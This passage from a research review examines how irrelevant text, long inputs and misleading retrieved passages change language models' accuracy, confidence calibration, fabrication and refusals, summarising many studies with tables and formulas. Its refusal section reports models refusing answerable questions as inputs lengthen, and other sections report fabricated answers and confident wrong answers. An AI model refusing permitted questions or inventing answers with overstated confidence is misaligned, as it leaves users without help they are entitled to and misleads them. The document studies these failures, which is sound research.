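Extra checking helps more once the irrelevant text is removed. *Reasoning Shift* took reasoning traces for olympiad problems preceded by Shakespeare text and added the sentence "Wait, let's check everything again." With Shakespeare still in the prompt, Gemma 4 31B's accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3%. With Shakespeare removed, the same traces led to 71.8%, close to the baseline of 72.7%. Removing the text helped Qwen3.5-27B much less, with accuracy of 69.3% compared with 68.5% when the text stayed and 74.5% in the baseline.

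Asking for more effort did not solve the problem either. The best of several prompts demanded maximum effort and told the model to document every step and rejected idea. With this prompt, gpt-oss-120b wrote about 14% more both with and without the Shakespeare text, so its traces were still 51% shorter when the text was present. Its accuracy with the text fell from 64.0% to 61.8%. The other two models gained about three to four points with the text present, and Qwen3.5-27B did so without writing longer traces.

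Fine-tuning, or further training on selected examples, restored the length of the reasoning but only part of the accuracy. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on a tenth of its original reasoning data, most of it with up to 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text or conversation added. On MATH-500 with 32,000 unrelated tokens, the model's average trace grew from 1,908 to 2,806 tokens, close to the 2,869 that the fine-tuned model wrote without added text. Accuracy with the added text rose from 91.4% to 93.8%, still below the fine-tuned model's 96.1% without it. After 32,000 tokens of unrelated conversation, the fine-tuned model scored only 89.8%, barely above the original model's 89.1%. The researchers didn't repeat the confidence test after either remedy, so it is unknown whether longer traces bring the confidence ratings back down.

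### Accuracy when only the length changes

A long input can lower accuracy even when the model can find all the information it needs. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, split short problems into evidence and a question, then put filler between them. To test whether the model could still find both parts, they asked it in a separate run to copy them out exactly. When irrelevant essays brought the input to 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B copied 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems without a mistake, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%.

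Accuracy also fell when the filler was only whitespace, and when the evidence stood immediately before the question. In another version, the researchers blocked the model from attending to the filler, so the only difference from the short prompt was the greater distance between evidence and question. Accuracy still dropped by a similar amount. Failure to find the evidence and distracting content can't fully explain these losses.

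Commercial models of that time varied widely. With 30,000 tokens of whitespace, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on school mathematics and Gemini gained 6.2. Claude 3.5 fell from 82.2% to 14.6% on general-knowledge questions with four options. Guessing would score about 25%, so many of those failures were probably something other than an ordinary wrong choice, such as a refusal or an unusable reply. In a similar example from the paper, a model repeats the equations it needs after 25,000 spaces, then replies that it lacks the information to solve them.

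More recent models also lose accuracy on longer inputs. In *General Decision Models* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model built for decisions, all did worse as the context grew. Jev scored 93.5% on examples of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens and 74.5% on those around 20,000. On *CL-bench* (2026), which tests whether models can learn from material in the prompt, most models solved about 25% to 35% of tasks with inputs under 4,000 tokens and 5% to 10% of those above 32,000. Some of these results compare different tasks at different lengths, so part of the drop may come from harder tasks rather than longer inputs.

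Accuracy doesn't always decline steadily as inputs get longer. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) tested inputs of 2,000 to 16,000 tokens and found that accuracy fell on average with length, but the accuracy of two Qwen3 models dipped at 4,000 tokens and partly recovered at 8,000. A test that compared only one short and one long input length would miss such a dip.

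One remedy is to shorten the input before the model answers. Du and colleagues had GPT-4o recite the relevant evidence and then answer from a new prompt containing only that evidence and the question, which improved its results on a long-context benchmark by up to 4%. *You don't need long context* (2026) let models read selected parts of the input from files, with compaction as a fallback. This matched or beat reading the whole input on almost all of seven benchmarks. If the confidence shift in Qwen3-32B is typical, shorter inputs should also make ratings more cautious, but these experiments measured only accuracy.

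### Stable averages and changed answers

Average accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change a great deal. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put 10,000 tokens of meaningless made-up words before questions from four benchmarks. They sampled 20 answers to each question without the added text and 20 with it, spread over ten different sets of made-up words. If $s_{i0}$ is the chance of a correct answer to question $i$ on its own and $s_{ij}$ is the chance with text $j$, the change for that question is

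$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} s_{ij} - s_{i0}$$

where $M$ is the number of texts. The ordinary change in accuracy is the average of $\Delta_i$, in which gains and losses cancel. The researchers also averaged its absolute value, which they call instability, and measured the average loss among the worst-affected 10% of questions. Random variation between samples would make both measures positive even if the text had no effect, so they estimated that amount from the answers without added text and subtracted it.

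On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, GPT-5.4's average accuracy fell by only 2.1 points, but it fell by 26.2 points on the worst-affected tenth of questions. GPT-5.5 was steadier, with an average gain of 0.3 points and a loss of 10.0 in the worst tenth. Mistral Large 3 lost 3.0 points on average on GPQA and 53.2 in the worst tenth. All three models ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. Allowing GPT-5.4 a little reasoning made it much less unstable, but its accuracy still fell sharply on some questions, and more reasoning didn't reliably reduce the losses in the worst tenth.

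It is hard to predict which answers unrelated text will change. On MMLU-Pro, the changes in one model had on average no correlation with those in another, so a list of fragile questions for one model would be of little use for another. For GPT-5.4, the changes caused by 10 tokens of made-up words had a correlation of 0.59 with those caused by 100 tokens, but only 0.08 with those caused by 10,000. A test with 10 tokens therefore does little to predict which answers will change in a long prompt.

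Zhang and colleagues measured how much the correctness of a model's answers to each question varied between samples without added text, which is closely related to confidence based on agreement. Accuracy tended to change more under load on questions with more variation, but the correlation was only 0.21 when separate samples supplied the two measurements. Variation didn't predict whether accuracy on a question would rise or fall. This bears on whether load reduces AUROC, because new errors fall somewhat more often on questions where the model was already unsure, as do the losses on harder problems in *Reasoning Shift*. Low confidence could therefore help identify some of them. But with such a weak correlation, many large changes must involve questions on which the model had seemed sure.

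The usual calibration measures can miss such changes completely. Suppose a model answers each of two questions correctly 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence on both. With unrelated text in the prompt, it answers one correctly 60% of the time and the other 100% of the time, but still reports 80% confidence on both. Average accuracy is unchanged, so the overconfidence gap and ECE stay at zero, and the Brier score stays at 0.16. Only repeated answers to each question, with and without the unrelated text, would show that confidence is now 20 points too high on one question and 20 points too low on the other.

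### Invented facts and refusals

Long inputs also change how models handle questions that the text doesn't answer. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, generated collections of documents from a database, so the right answer to every question was known in advance. Some questions were about entities that appeared nowhere in the documents, or about details that a particular document left out. Any specific answer about a missing entity had to be invented, and Roig counted errors on both kinds of question as fabrication.

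From 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, overall accuracy fell for 25 of the 26 models tested at both lengths, with a median loss of 10.4 points. The fabrication rate, taken as each model's lowest across several sampling settings, rose for 19 models and fell for seven. The rate for the best model, GLM 4.5, rose from 1.2% to 3.2%. GLM 4.7's rate fell from 16.3% to 10.4%, but reached 46.7% at 200,000 tokens. All 11 models tested at that length fabricated answers more than 10% of the time. Some of the improvements at 128,000 tokens may not reflect better judgement, because Llama 3.1 8B and two other weak models that fabricated less also became much worse at finding facts that were in the documents.

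By contrast, Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, found no fabrications in 5,760 answers. He filled prompts of 2,000 to 512,000 tokens with facts about invented star systems, guilds and creatures, and asked five models about facts that the text didn't state. However, refusals rose steeply on another type of question, in which the user states a wrong fact and asks whether it is right. One gives a star's width as 500 thousand kilometres, although the text gives 412 thousand. The table shows the share of these questions that each model refused to answer.

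| Model | 2,000 tokens | 16,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 | 512,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0% | 14.2% | 70.4% | 89.6% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.4% | 5.8% | 31.7% | 21.7% | 57.9% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 4.2% | 35.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen 27B | 0.8% | 0.0% | 12.5% | 36.2% | – | – |
| Qwen 35B | 3.8% | 9.6% | 8.8% | 15.4% | – | – |

The models refused more often as inputs approached the maximum length they could take, though the rise was uneven. The questions also changed with input length, which could have caused some of the rise. When Eliav repeated a fixed set of 20 questions at every length, refusals still rose.

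Refusals also weaken the result on fabrication. When a fact is missing from the text, declining to answer counts as correct, so a model that refused every question would have a perfect record. Eliav acknowledges this problem. Refusals also account for some failures on questions about facts that were in the text. When the facts were in formatted lists within a 512,000-token prompt, Claude Sonnet 5 said it had too little information in three quarters of its failures on such questions.

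The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because they used different models and different kinds of missing facts. Roig tested only models with publicly available weights, whereas three of Eliav's five were commercial. But together they show that longer inputs don't always make models invent more. *ClinTraceBench* (2026) asked four models 1,500 questions that couldn't be answered from patient records. Every model correctly declined 5 to 30 points less often with the full history than with only the last visit. More than half of the genuine failures with the full history were invented values. Long inputs can therefore make a model answer too often or refuse too often.

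### How refusals distort calibration figures

Calibration scores have no obvious way to count refusals. A refusal may come without a confidence value, and any value it has could refer to the missing answer or to the claim that the information is absent. In an invented example, a model receives 100 questions under load, all of which the text answers. It refuses 60 and answers the other 40 with 90% confidence, getting 36 right. It also reports 90% confidence that its refusals are correct. An evaluator could score these results in at least three ways.

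| Treatment of the 60 refusals | Mean confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.50 |
| Count them as failures with 90% confidence | 90% | 36% | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Count them as failures with 0% confidence | 36% | 36% | 0 | 0.97 |

Depending on the scoring rule, the model appears perfectly calibrated or badly overconfident, and its AUROC ranges from chance to almost perfect. If a study doesn't explain how it treated refusals, a change in its calibration figures with unrelated text or longer inputs could simply reflect a change in how often the model answered.

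Leaving refusals out also changes which questions count. If the model refuses mostly hard questions, the remaining ones are easier, and comparing them with the full set from the short prompt makes load look less harmful than it is. An evaluator can limit the confidence comparison to questions the model answered in both conditions, but this leaves out the questions lost to refusal. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) notes that a system that may decline needs figures for both its coverage (the share of cases it decides) and its error on those cases. In the example, coverage is 40%, which makes the first row much less reassuring. If another model or a person takes over the refused cases, the relevant result is that of the whole system.

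When the input lacks the answer, refusing to answer is correct, and a model's confidence that the answer is missing can be well or badly calibrated. Scoring these refusals together with refusals of answerable questions would hide whether a model had become better at recognising missing information or just more reluctant to answer.

### What accuracy alone cannot show

The surveys by Roig and Eliav recorded models' answers but not their confidence, so they cannot show whether the overconfidence gap changed. In Roig's survey, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell from 66.6% at 32,000 tokens to 38.4% at 128,000. If its mean confidence stayed the same, the gap grew by 28 points. If its confidence also fell by 28 points, the gap didn't change, and a larger fall would have made the model less overconfident. Fabricated answers don't show whether the gap changed either, because a model could invent a name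 and give it only 20% confidence.

For some models, the gap between confidence and accuracy can reasonably be expected to widen. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* found that small chat models may report near-maximum confidence whether they are right or wrong, so their confidence may barely fall when their accuracy does. This inference combines results from different models and tasks, and it applies only to the gap, not to AUROC.

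No published study appears to report ECE at several lengths of unrelated input. The closest work, *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024), found that as models received longer inputs, the entropy of their token predictions fell and the probability of their top choice rose. The paper describes this as greater confidence and raises the possibility of overconfidence. However, it studies how distant text helps models predict what comes next, and greater confidence may be justified when the extra text is useful, but not when it is unrelated, such as Shakespeare placed before a mathematics problem.

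Small differences in length may also have no effect on confidence. *GreekMMLU* (2026) found correlations close to zero between the length of Greek exam questions and the models' average confidence. Those questions are short and contain no unrelated text, so the result doesn't conflict with the ratings of Qwen3-32B, which changed most when 16,000 tokens of unrelated text were added.

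## Irrelevant and misleading passages among the evidence

A model can easily dismiss Shakespeare text placed before a mathematics problem, because nothing in the plays could be the answer. Retrieval-augmented generation is harder, because a search component adds passages to the prompt that seem to match the question. Some support the right answer, but others are useless, or are on the right subject but false. The model's confidence should then depend on the quality of the passages as well as on its own knowledge.

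### Types of distractor

In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) sort passages by what they contribute to the answer. A gold passage supports the correct answer and a counterfactual passage supports a wrong one. A relevant passage is on the subject but doesn't contain the answer, and an irrelevant passage has nothing to do with the question. Relevant passages can match the names in the question, the kind of fact it asks for, or only its theme. The table applies these types to an invented example, the question "Who designed the Sydney Opera House?"

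| Type | What a passage might say |
|---|---|
| Gold | Jørn Utzon won the competition to design the opera house. |
| Counterfactual | Eero Saarinen designed the opera house. |
| Relevant (same name) | The opera house opened in 1973. |
| Relevant (same kind of fact) | Frank Gehry designed the Guggenheim Museum in Bilbao. |
| Relevant (same theme) | Concrete shells let architects roof large halls without columns. |
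| Irrelevant | Potatoes grow best in loose soil. |

Researchers use the word "distractor" for every type except the first. They also use it for wrong options in a multiple-choice question and for sentences that urge the model to change its answer. These affect confidence so differently that a finding about "distractors" means little unless we know which type was tested.

### Useless and false passages beside a good one

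Liu and colleagues began by measuring stated confidence with ordinary retrieval. Four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered questions from four datasets, using the top three Wikipedia passages from one of two search methods. Averaged over the datasets, ECE was between 0.41 and 0.58 for every combination of model and search method, and AUROC was between 0.55 and 0.68. These figures do not separate searches that missed the evidence from searches that returned it alongside distractors.

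To separate the problems, the researchers gave two of the models the gold passage either alone or with two distractors of one type. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the distractors. The table averages the results over the four datasets and the three positions of the gold passage.

| Passages | Llama 3.1 8B: ECE | Llama 3.1 8B: AUROC | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B: ECE | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
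| Gold only | 0.09 | 0.68 | 0.11 | 0.65 |
| Gold and two relevant | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| Gold and two irrelevant | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.61 |
| Gold and two counterfactual | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

Counterfactual passages did by far the most damage. On the two datasets the paper examines most closely, adding these passages left mean confidence about level, so the rise in ECE must come mostly from lost accuracy. The paper gives that rise as 31.6% for Llama and 35.1% for the DeepSeek model, which are percentage points of ECE rather than relative changes. Llama's ECE on those datasets averaged about 0.11 with the gold passage alone, and a relative rise of 31.6% would have taken it only to about 0.14.

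AUROC was near 0.5, so confidence no longer helped to identify the wrong answers. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, Llama's AUROC with counterfactual passages was between 0.29 and 0.40, so the model tended to be more confident when it was wrong than when it was right.

Mean confidence rose when either relevant or irrelevant passages joined the gold passage, although neither kind added any evidence. In *Reasoning Shift*, unrelated text likewise raised Qwen3-32B's ratings of its own solutions. The added passages raised ECE only a little, and hardly at all for the DeepSeek model. The greater harm was to AUROC, which irrelevant passages cut by a reported 8.6% for Llama and 15.7% for the DeepSeek model on the two closely examined datasets. Recalibration could remove much of the extra ECE but could not restore the lost separation between right and wrong answers. On StrategyQA, however,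 irrelevant passages didn't lower the DeepSeek model's AUROC.

When Llama received only irrelevant passages, its ECE was 0.27 and its AUROC 0.74, higher than with the gold passage alone. This is likely because the model then relied on memory, and its confidence distinguishes fairly well between facts it remembers and facts it doesn't. With only counterfactual passages, ECE reached 0.78 and AUROC fell to 0.42. False evidence therefore seems to make confidence much less reliable than missing evidence does.

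Flawed retrieval can still be better than none. Llama's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.54 and an AUROC of 0.59 without passages, compared with 0.46 and 0.64 with passages from one of the search methods. Liu and colleagues suggest that retrieved text may provide cues about what information a model has and what it lacks. Higher accuracy could also explain the lower ECE.

All these results come from small models reading three short passages. They don't show how a much larger model handles fifty search results, or how confidence changes as the share of distractors grows.

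### Training a model to discount bad passages

Liu and colleagues propose three rules for a model's confidence when it is given retrieved passages. Let $f(q, P)$ be the model's answer and confidence on question $q$ given passages $P$, and let $\varnothing$ mean no passages.

- **Conflict independence:** if the passages include counterfactual ones, the model should respond as if it had none, so $f(q, P) \approx f(q, \varnothing)$.
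- **Noise invariance:** irrelevant passages $P_{\text{irr}}$ should make no difference, so $f(q, P) \approx f(q, P \setminus P_{\text{irr}})$.
- **Parametric fallback:** if no passage contains the answer, the model should rely on what it learned in training, so again $f(q, P) \approx f(q, \varnothing)$.

The conflict rule is the most debatable. One of the conflicting passages may be right while the model's memory is out of date, and a system that ignores both loses the main benefit of retrieval. The paper acknowledges this and defends the rule as a way to avoid overconfidence rather than to find the truth.

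The training data came from the models themselves:

1. The researchers took questions from HotpotQA, whose answers require combining several facts, and built groups of three passages. Some groups contained a gold passage and at least one counterfactual, some a gold passage with relevant or irrelevant ones, and some no evidence at all.
2. Each model wrote 16 responses to each question. In each, it judged every passage, judged whether the group consistently pointed to an answer, and then gave its own answer and confidence.
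3. A program discarded responses that misjudged the passages or didn't apply the rules.
4. For each question, the program kept the response with the lowest Brier score.
5. After balancing the three kinds of group, 1,945 examples remained of the 96,000 responses each model had written, and the researchers fine-tuned each model on its own examples.

Compared with a plain prompt, training lowered average ECE by 10.9 points with three passages and by 8.0 points with five, a passage count the models hadn't seen in training. With ordinary retrieval by one of the search methods, ECE fell by 19.1 points. The trained models were still far from calibrated, with ECE between 0.26 and 0.34 in the three-passage test.

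Putting the rules in the prompt without training achieved about half of the improvement in ECE, but average AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.64, whereas training raised it to 0.73. Fine-tuning on the same answers and confidence values without the reasoning produced no average gain in ECE, so the judgements about passages seem to matter. Accuracy rose by one to two points in three models but fell by about five in Llama. A model that learns to distrust its passages may sometimes ignore good ones.

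### Whether confidence reflects the quality of the evidence

In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) gave models trivia questions with one document at a time. The document was correct (the original evidence), incorrect (the same text with the answer replaced by a false one) or irrelevant (a document from a different question). Llama 3 8B answered 70.8% of questions correctly with no document, 88.8% with the correct document, 57.9% with an irrelevant one and 35.8% with the incorrect one.

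The researchers then compared each model's stated confidence on the same question when given different documents. Averaged over four models, confidence was higher with the correct document than with the incorrect one in only about 20% of cases. It was higher with the correct document than with the irrelevant one in 66% of cases when the model rated an answer it had already written, and in 79% when it rated its chance of answering before writing anything.

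The 20% figure counts only cases where confidence was strictly higher with the correct document, so a model that said 95% both times counted as failing. Kim and Kang found such ties in 46% of their pairs, so many of the remaining cases may be ties rather than cases of higher confidence with the false document. Either way, stated confidence rarely dropped when the document was false.

An internal measure did much better. It compares how closely the model's output follows the document with how much its stored knowledge contributes, and it favoured the correct document over the incorrect one in 79% of cases. The probability of the correct answer did so in 85%, but a deployed system couldn't use it because calculating it requires knowing the answer. The internal measure requires access to the model's activations but not the answer. This result is further evidence that activations can contain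 information missing from stated confidence.

These results help to explain the effect of irrelevant passages in *NOVA*. Confidence usually falls, as it should, when an irrelevant document replaces the evidence, but it rises when irrelevant passages are added alongside the evidence. The models apparently detect when an answer has no support, but useless text still affects their confidence once they have found some support.

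Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, gave GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B three passages with each of 100 questions about common misconceptions, and varied the number of false passages from zero to three. The table shows the share of questions each model got wrong with the passages, among those it had answered correctly without them.

| False passages | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
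|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 37.8% | 41.7% |
| 1 of 3 | 41.9% | 47.9% |
| 2 of 3 | 45.9% | 58.3% |
| 3 of 3 | 56.8% | 56.3% |

The clean passages came from an automatic search and may not always have contained the answer, which would explain why so many correct answers disappeared even without false passages. GPT-4o fell a further 19 points when the number of false passages rose from zero to three.

Yigit-Sert also rated how assertively each answer was worded, from 0 for hedged to 2 for definite. With three false passages, both models' wrong answers scored about 1.6 points higher than their wrong answers with clean passages. Since the scale ends at 2, the wrong answers with clean passages must have averaged 0.4 or less. They were mostly hedged, and some may have been statements that the passages didn't settle the question. The models therefore probably switched from hedging to repeating false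 claims, rather than making the same mistakes in stronger language. Readers have more trouble spotting a repeated false claim than a hedged failure. Assertive wording isn't a probability, though, so these scores don't measure calibration.

### Token entropy rises with more distractors

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) report in *Lost in the Noise* that confidence, measured from token probabilities, fell when distractors were added, whereas it stayed level or rose in the studies discussed so far. Their benchmark, NoisyBench, adds distractors to 11 existing datasets that cover retrieval, reasoning, alignment (such as social bias) and tool use. Each of its 2,766 questions appears in a clean version and in versions with random documents, random past conversations or a hard negative, which is text that resembles the task but doesn't help with it.

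All seven models lost accuracy with every kind of distractor. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score was 77.8 on clean questions, 70.8 with random documents, 62.5 with random conversations and 48.0 with hard negatives. The losses varied widely by dataset. With hard negatives, its score fell from 84.0 to 33.0 on one retrieval dataset, but only from 65.6 to 64.0 on another and from 87.7 to 83.2 on competition mathematics.

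The headline drop of 80.6% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B with hard negatives depends heavily on the type of average. Lee and colleagues use the harmonic mean, which gives great weight to very low scores, and the model's score on one tool-use task fell from 10.2 to 0.8. With the arithmetic mean of the same 11 scores, the drop is about 45%.

To study uncertainty, the researchers gave models between zero and ten hard negatives per question. For each answer, they calculated the entropy at every token over the ten most likely candidates, then averaged the ten highest entropies. This average rose steadily with the number of hard negatives, and they interpret the rise as lower confidence.

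Stated confidence and token entropy therefore appear to move in opposite directions. The closest match between the studies is the relevant passages in *NOVA*, since hard negatives also look useful without being so. Two relevant passages raised stated confidence, while additional hard negatives raised entropy. But neither study recorded both measures on the same answers, and they differ in several other ways:

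| | *NOVA* | *Lost in the Noise* |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Stated confidence in the answer | Entropy at the ten most uncertain tokens |
| Distractors | Two of one kind (relevant, irrelevant or counterfactual) | Zero to ten hard negatives |
| Tasks | Short factual questions | Retrieval, reasoning, alignment and tool use |
| Models | Four, with 7 to 8 billion parameters | Seven, from 4 billion parameters to Gemini 2.5 Pro |
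| Calibration | ECE and AUROC | Neither |

Both findings can be true. Kumaran and colleagues found that token probabilities explain little of the variation in stated confidence, so one can change without the other. A model might spread its probability across several passages it could discuss next, which raises entropy in the middle of its output, and still state 95% confidence at the end.

Longer outputs could also explain some of the rise in entropy. Lee and colleagues found that models wrote more reasoning, but were less accurate, when a distractor was more similar to the question. Rodionov and colleagues, by contrast, saw shorter reasoning after unrelated text. If the score includes the reasoning, a longer output gives it more tokens from which to take its ten highest values, so those values will tend to be higher even if the model is no less certain about the typical token.

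Higher entropy would be useful if it occurred mainly on wrong answers, but the experiment doesn't test this. Both studies used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, so researchers could settle much of the question by giving it zero to ten relevant passages alongside the gold one and recording stated confidence, entropy and correctness for every answer.

As with confidence, some kinds of training can make accuracy more robust to distractors. Fine-tuning on examples with distractors lowered average scores in most of the settings that Lee and colleagues tested. Reinforcement learning worked better, especially when it also rewarded identifying the useful information. With hard negatives, Qwen3-4B's average score rose from 24.6 to 31.5 with a reward for correct answers, and to 33.4 with the additional reward. They didn't measure confidence after training, so their results don't show whether a model that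 gets better at finding the right passage also becomes better calibrated.

### Wrong answers in a list of options

*Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) finds that distractors greatly improve calibration. Chhikara asked six models 4,326 short factual questions, once in open form and once with four options. The options were the correct answer and three distractors, which were plausible wrong answers that GPT-4o mini wrote.

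| Model | Accuracy, open | ECE, open | Accuracy, options | ECE, options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 0.450 | 73.4% | 0.037 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 20.4% | 0.612 | 65.4% | 0.165 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.5% | 0.750 | 47.4% | 0.320 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.8% | 0.810 | 44.0% | 0.361 |

This doesn't contradict the other experiments, because the list also contains the right answer. The model only has to compare four candidates rather than recall a fact, and a random guess is right a quarter of the time. The wrong options also mention false answers without giving evidence for them, whereas a counterfactual passage presents a false claim as true.

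Chhikara attributes the better calibration to the constraint that options impose. Higher accuracy seems to explain most of the improvement, although comparing alternatives may well make a model more cautious. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its mean confidence equals accuracy plus ECE. On that assumption, GPT-4o's mean confidence was about 80% in the open form and 77% with options. GPT-4 Turbo's was about 82% in both, and Llama 3 8B's fell from 86% to 80%. By these rough estimates, confidence changed by only a few points while accuracy rose by about 40, which narrowed the gap between them.

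Showing the answer options made GPT-4o miss 137 questions that it had answered correctly in the open form, but it also correctly answered 1,569 that it had missed. To isolate the effect of the wrong options, an experiment would have to show them without the correct one, or compare the correct option alone with the full list.

### Using distraction to correct confidence

Distractors can also help estimate confidence. If a model abandons its answer as soon as someone suggests another, the answer was probably weak. *CaliDist* (Jawad and Caragea, 2026) uses this idea to calibrate models on tasks with a fixed set of labels, such as deciding whether one sentence contradicts another. Its distractors are assertions of a different label ("Wikipedia claims the answer is..."), questions about whether a different label could be right, or misleading cues inserted into the text that the model has to classify.

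Suppose the model first chooses label $\hat y$ with confidence $p$. The method then repeats the question with $k$ distractors, at least one for each label the model didn't choose. With distractor $j$, the model gives label $\tilde y_j$ with confidence $p'_j$. Two numbers describe how much its responses change:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbb{1}[\tilde y_j \ne \hat y]\; p'_j, \qquad \delta = \left|\,p - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} p'_j\right|$$

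Prediction instability $\mu$ is high when the model often switches labels and is confident in the new ones. Confidence instability $\delta$ is the change in average confidence. A reliability score combines them, with a tiny constant $\epsilon$ to prevent division by zero:

$$\lambda_{\text{raw}} = \frac{1-\mu}{\delta + \epsilon}$$

The method rescales this score to a range from 0 to 10, which gives $\lambda$, and uses it to shrink the original confidence:

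$$\text{corrected confidence} = \frac{p}{1 + e^{-\beta(\lambda - \alpha)}}$$

About 200 labelled examples from each task set the range for the rescaling and the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

In an invented example with three labels, a model starts with 90% confidence and is then tested with two distractors. If it keeps its label both times, with confidences of 88% and 86%, then $\mu = 0$, $\delta = 0.03$ and the raw score is about 33. If it switches to a new label with 80% confidence after one distractor and keeps its original label with 70% confidence after the other, then $\mu = 0.4$, $\delta = 0.15$ and the raw score is 4. Suppose raw scores on the labelled examples run from 0 to 40, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 1. The adjusted confidence is then still 90% in the first case but only 45% in the second.

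Jawad and Caragea tested the method on seven datasets and six models, and report that average ECE fell from 23% to 7%. The improvement depended on the type of confidence. The table gives average ECE and its range across the three distractor styles. The number of datasets in each average varies from three to seven, so rows aren't directly comparable.

| Model | Type of confidence | ECE before | ECE after |
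|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Token probability | 15.2% | 4.1–4.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | Token probability | 26.3% | 3.8–5.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | Token probability | 20.6% | 2.8–4.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Token probability | 17.5% | 4.3–5.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Stated | 18.0% | 9.5–10.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | Stated | 14.8% | 6.3–8.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | Stated | 11.9% | 10.9–12.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Stated | 12.7% | 12.3–13.0% |

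The formula may explain the weak results with stated confidence. Models often repeat the same round number, which makes $\delta$ zero and the raw score enormous. After rescaling, a few such scores would push nearly all the others towards zero. A zero $\delta$ can also reverse the intended order. If a model switches labels every time but always states 90% confidence, then $\mu = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0$, and its raw score is far higher than that of the stable answer in the example. The formula also can't correct underconfidence, because it only lowers the original figure.

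Any method that uses labelled examples to rescale confidence would produce some of the fall in ECE. With the same 200 examples, two standard recalibration methods gave Llama an ECE of 3.3% and 3.5% on one dataset, and *CaliDist* gave 2.8%. But the model's reaction to distractors also adds information that simple rescaling cannot. On four datasets, Qwen3 8B's AUROC rose by 4 to 10 points, for example from 0.606 to 0.707 in sorting questions by topic.

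The ECE figures measure calibration on the original question, without distractors. They don't show that a model's confidence is calibrated when its context already contains misleading passages. The model's first answer may then follow a false passage, and if the model firmly believes that passage, it could keep the same answer under further distraction. Computation also grows with the number of labels and the length of the context. A three-label task needs two more calls to the model, a ten-label task needs nine, and each call repeats the whole context.

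## Search results and large sets of available tools

In the experiments on retrieved passages, researchers chose what the model read. An agent with a search tool writes its own queries, decides whether to search again, and judges an answer based on the results. Tools can affect its confidence in two ways. Their output adds material that may or may not settle the question, and their descriptions add options to choose from before any tool has run. Several studies of tool output have recorded confidence, while studies of the number of available tools have measured accuracy.

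### Confidence in wrong answers after search and after code

Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model, in three conditions. In the first, direct prompting, the model had no tools. In the second, prompted tool use, the instructions told the model how to call a tool, but it received no further training. In the third, the researchers first trained the model to use the tool through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. The tool was a search tool for two sets of factual questions (NQ and HotpotQA) and a code interpreter, which runs Python programs that the model writes, for three sets of mathematics problems.

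The study's measure is the mean stated confidence on incorrect predictions. If $W$ is the set of questions that the model got wrong in all three conditions, and $c_i$ is its confidence in its answer to question $i$, then

$$\text{MCIP} = \frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{i \in W} c_i$$

Because $W$ is the same in every condition, a change in which questions the model misses can't affect the result.

| Task (tool) | Accuracy: direct | Accuracy: prompted | Accuracy: trained | MCIP: direct | MCIP: prompted | MCIP: trained |
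|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (search) | 15.5% | 34.3% | 43.1% | 87.9% | 90.1% | 94.8% |
| HotpotQA (search) | 18.7% | 22.4% | 27.4% | 85.9% | 91.1% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2024 (code) | 12.2% | 4.4% | 18.2% | 96.8% | 91.5% | 86.8% |
| AIME 2025 (code) | 15.7% | 5.8% | 19.8% | 96.8% | 90.4% | 87.9% |
| MATH-500 (code) | 63.4% | 48.6% | 77.0% | 97.1% | 91.3% | 89.0% |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and code made it less confident. Both differences between direct prompting and trained tool use were statistically significant. On NQ, confidence rose by 7 points, of which about 2 came with prompted search and the rest with training. Training alone can't explain the pattern, because it lowered confidence in the code experiments.

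Xuan and colleagues conclude that search markedly worsens calibration, but MCIP can't establish that because it measures only confidence on wrong answers, not confidence on correct answers or accuracy. If the model's overall confidence on NQ without search was close to its 88% on wrong answers, its confidence exceeded its accuracy by about 72 points. The trained search agent had an ECE of 0.528, so its gap was at most 53 points. Search seems to have raised this agent's confidence in its wrong answers but narrowed its overall gap, because accuracy rose much more than confidence. On HotpotQA, the gap was about 67 points without search and at most 70 with it.

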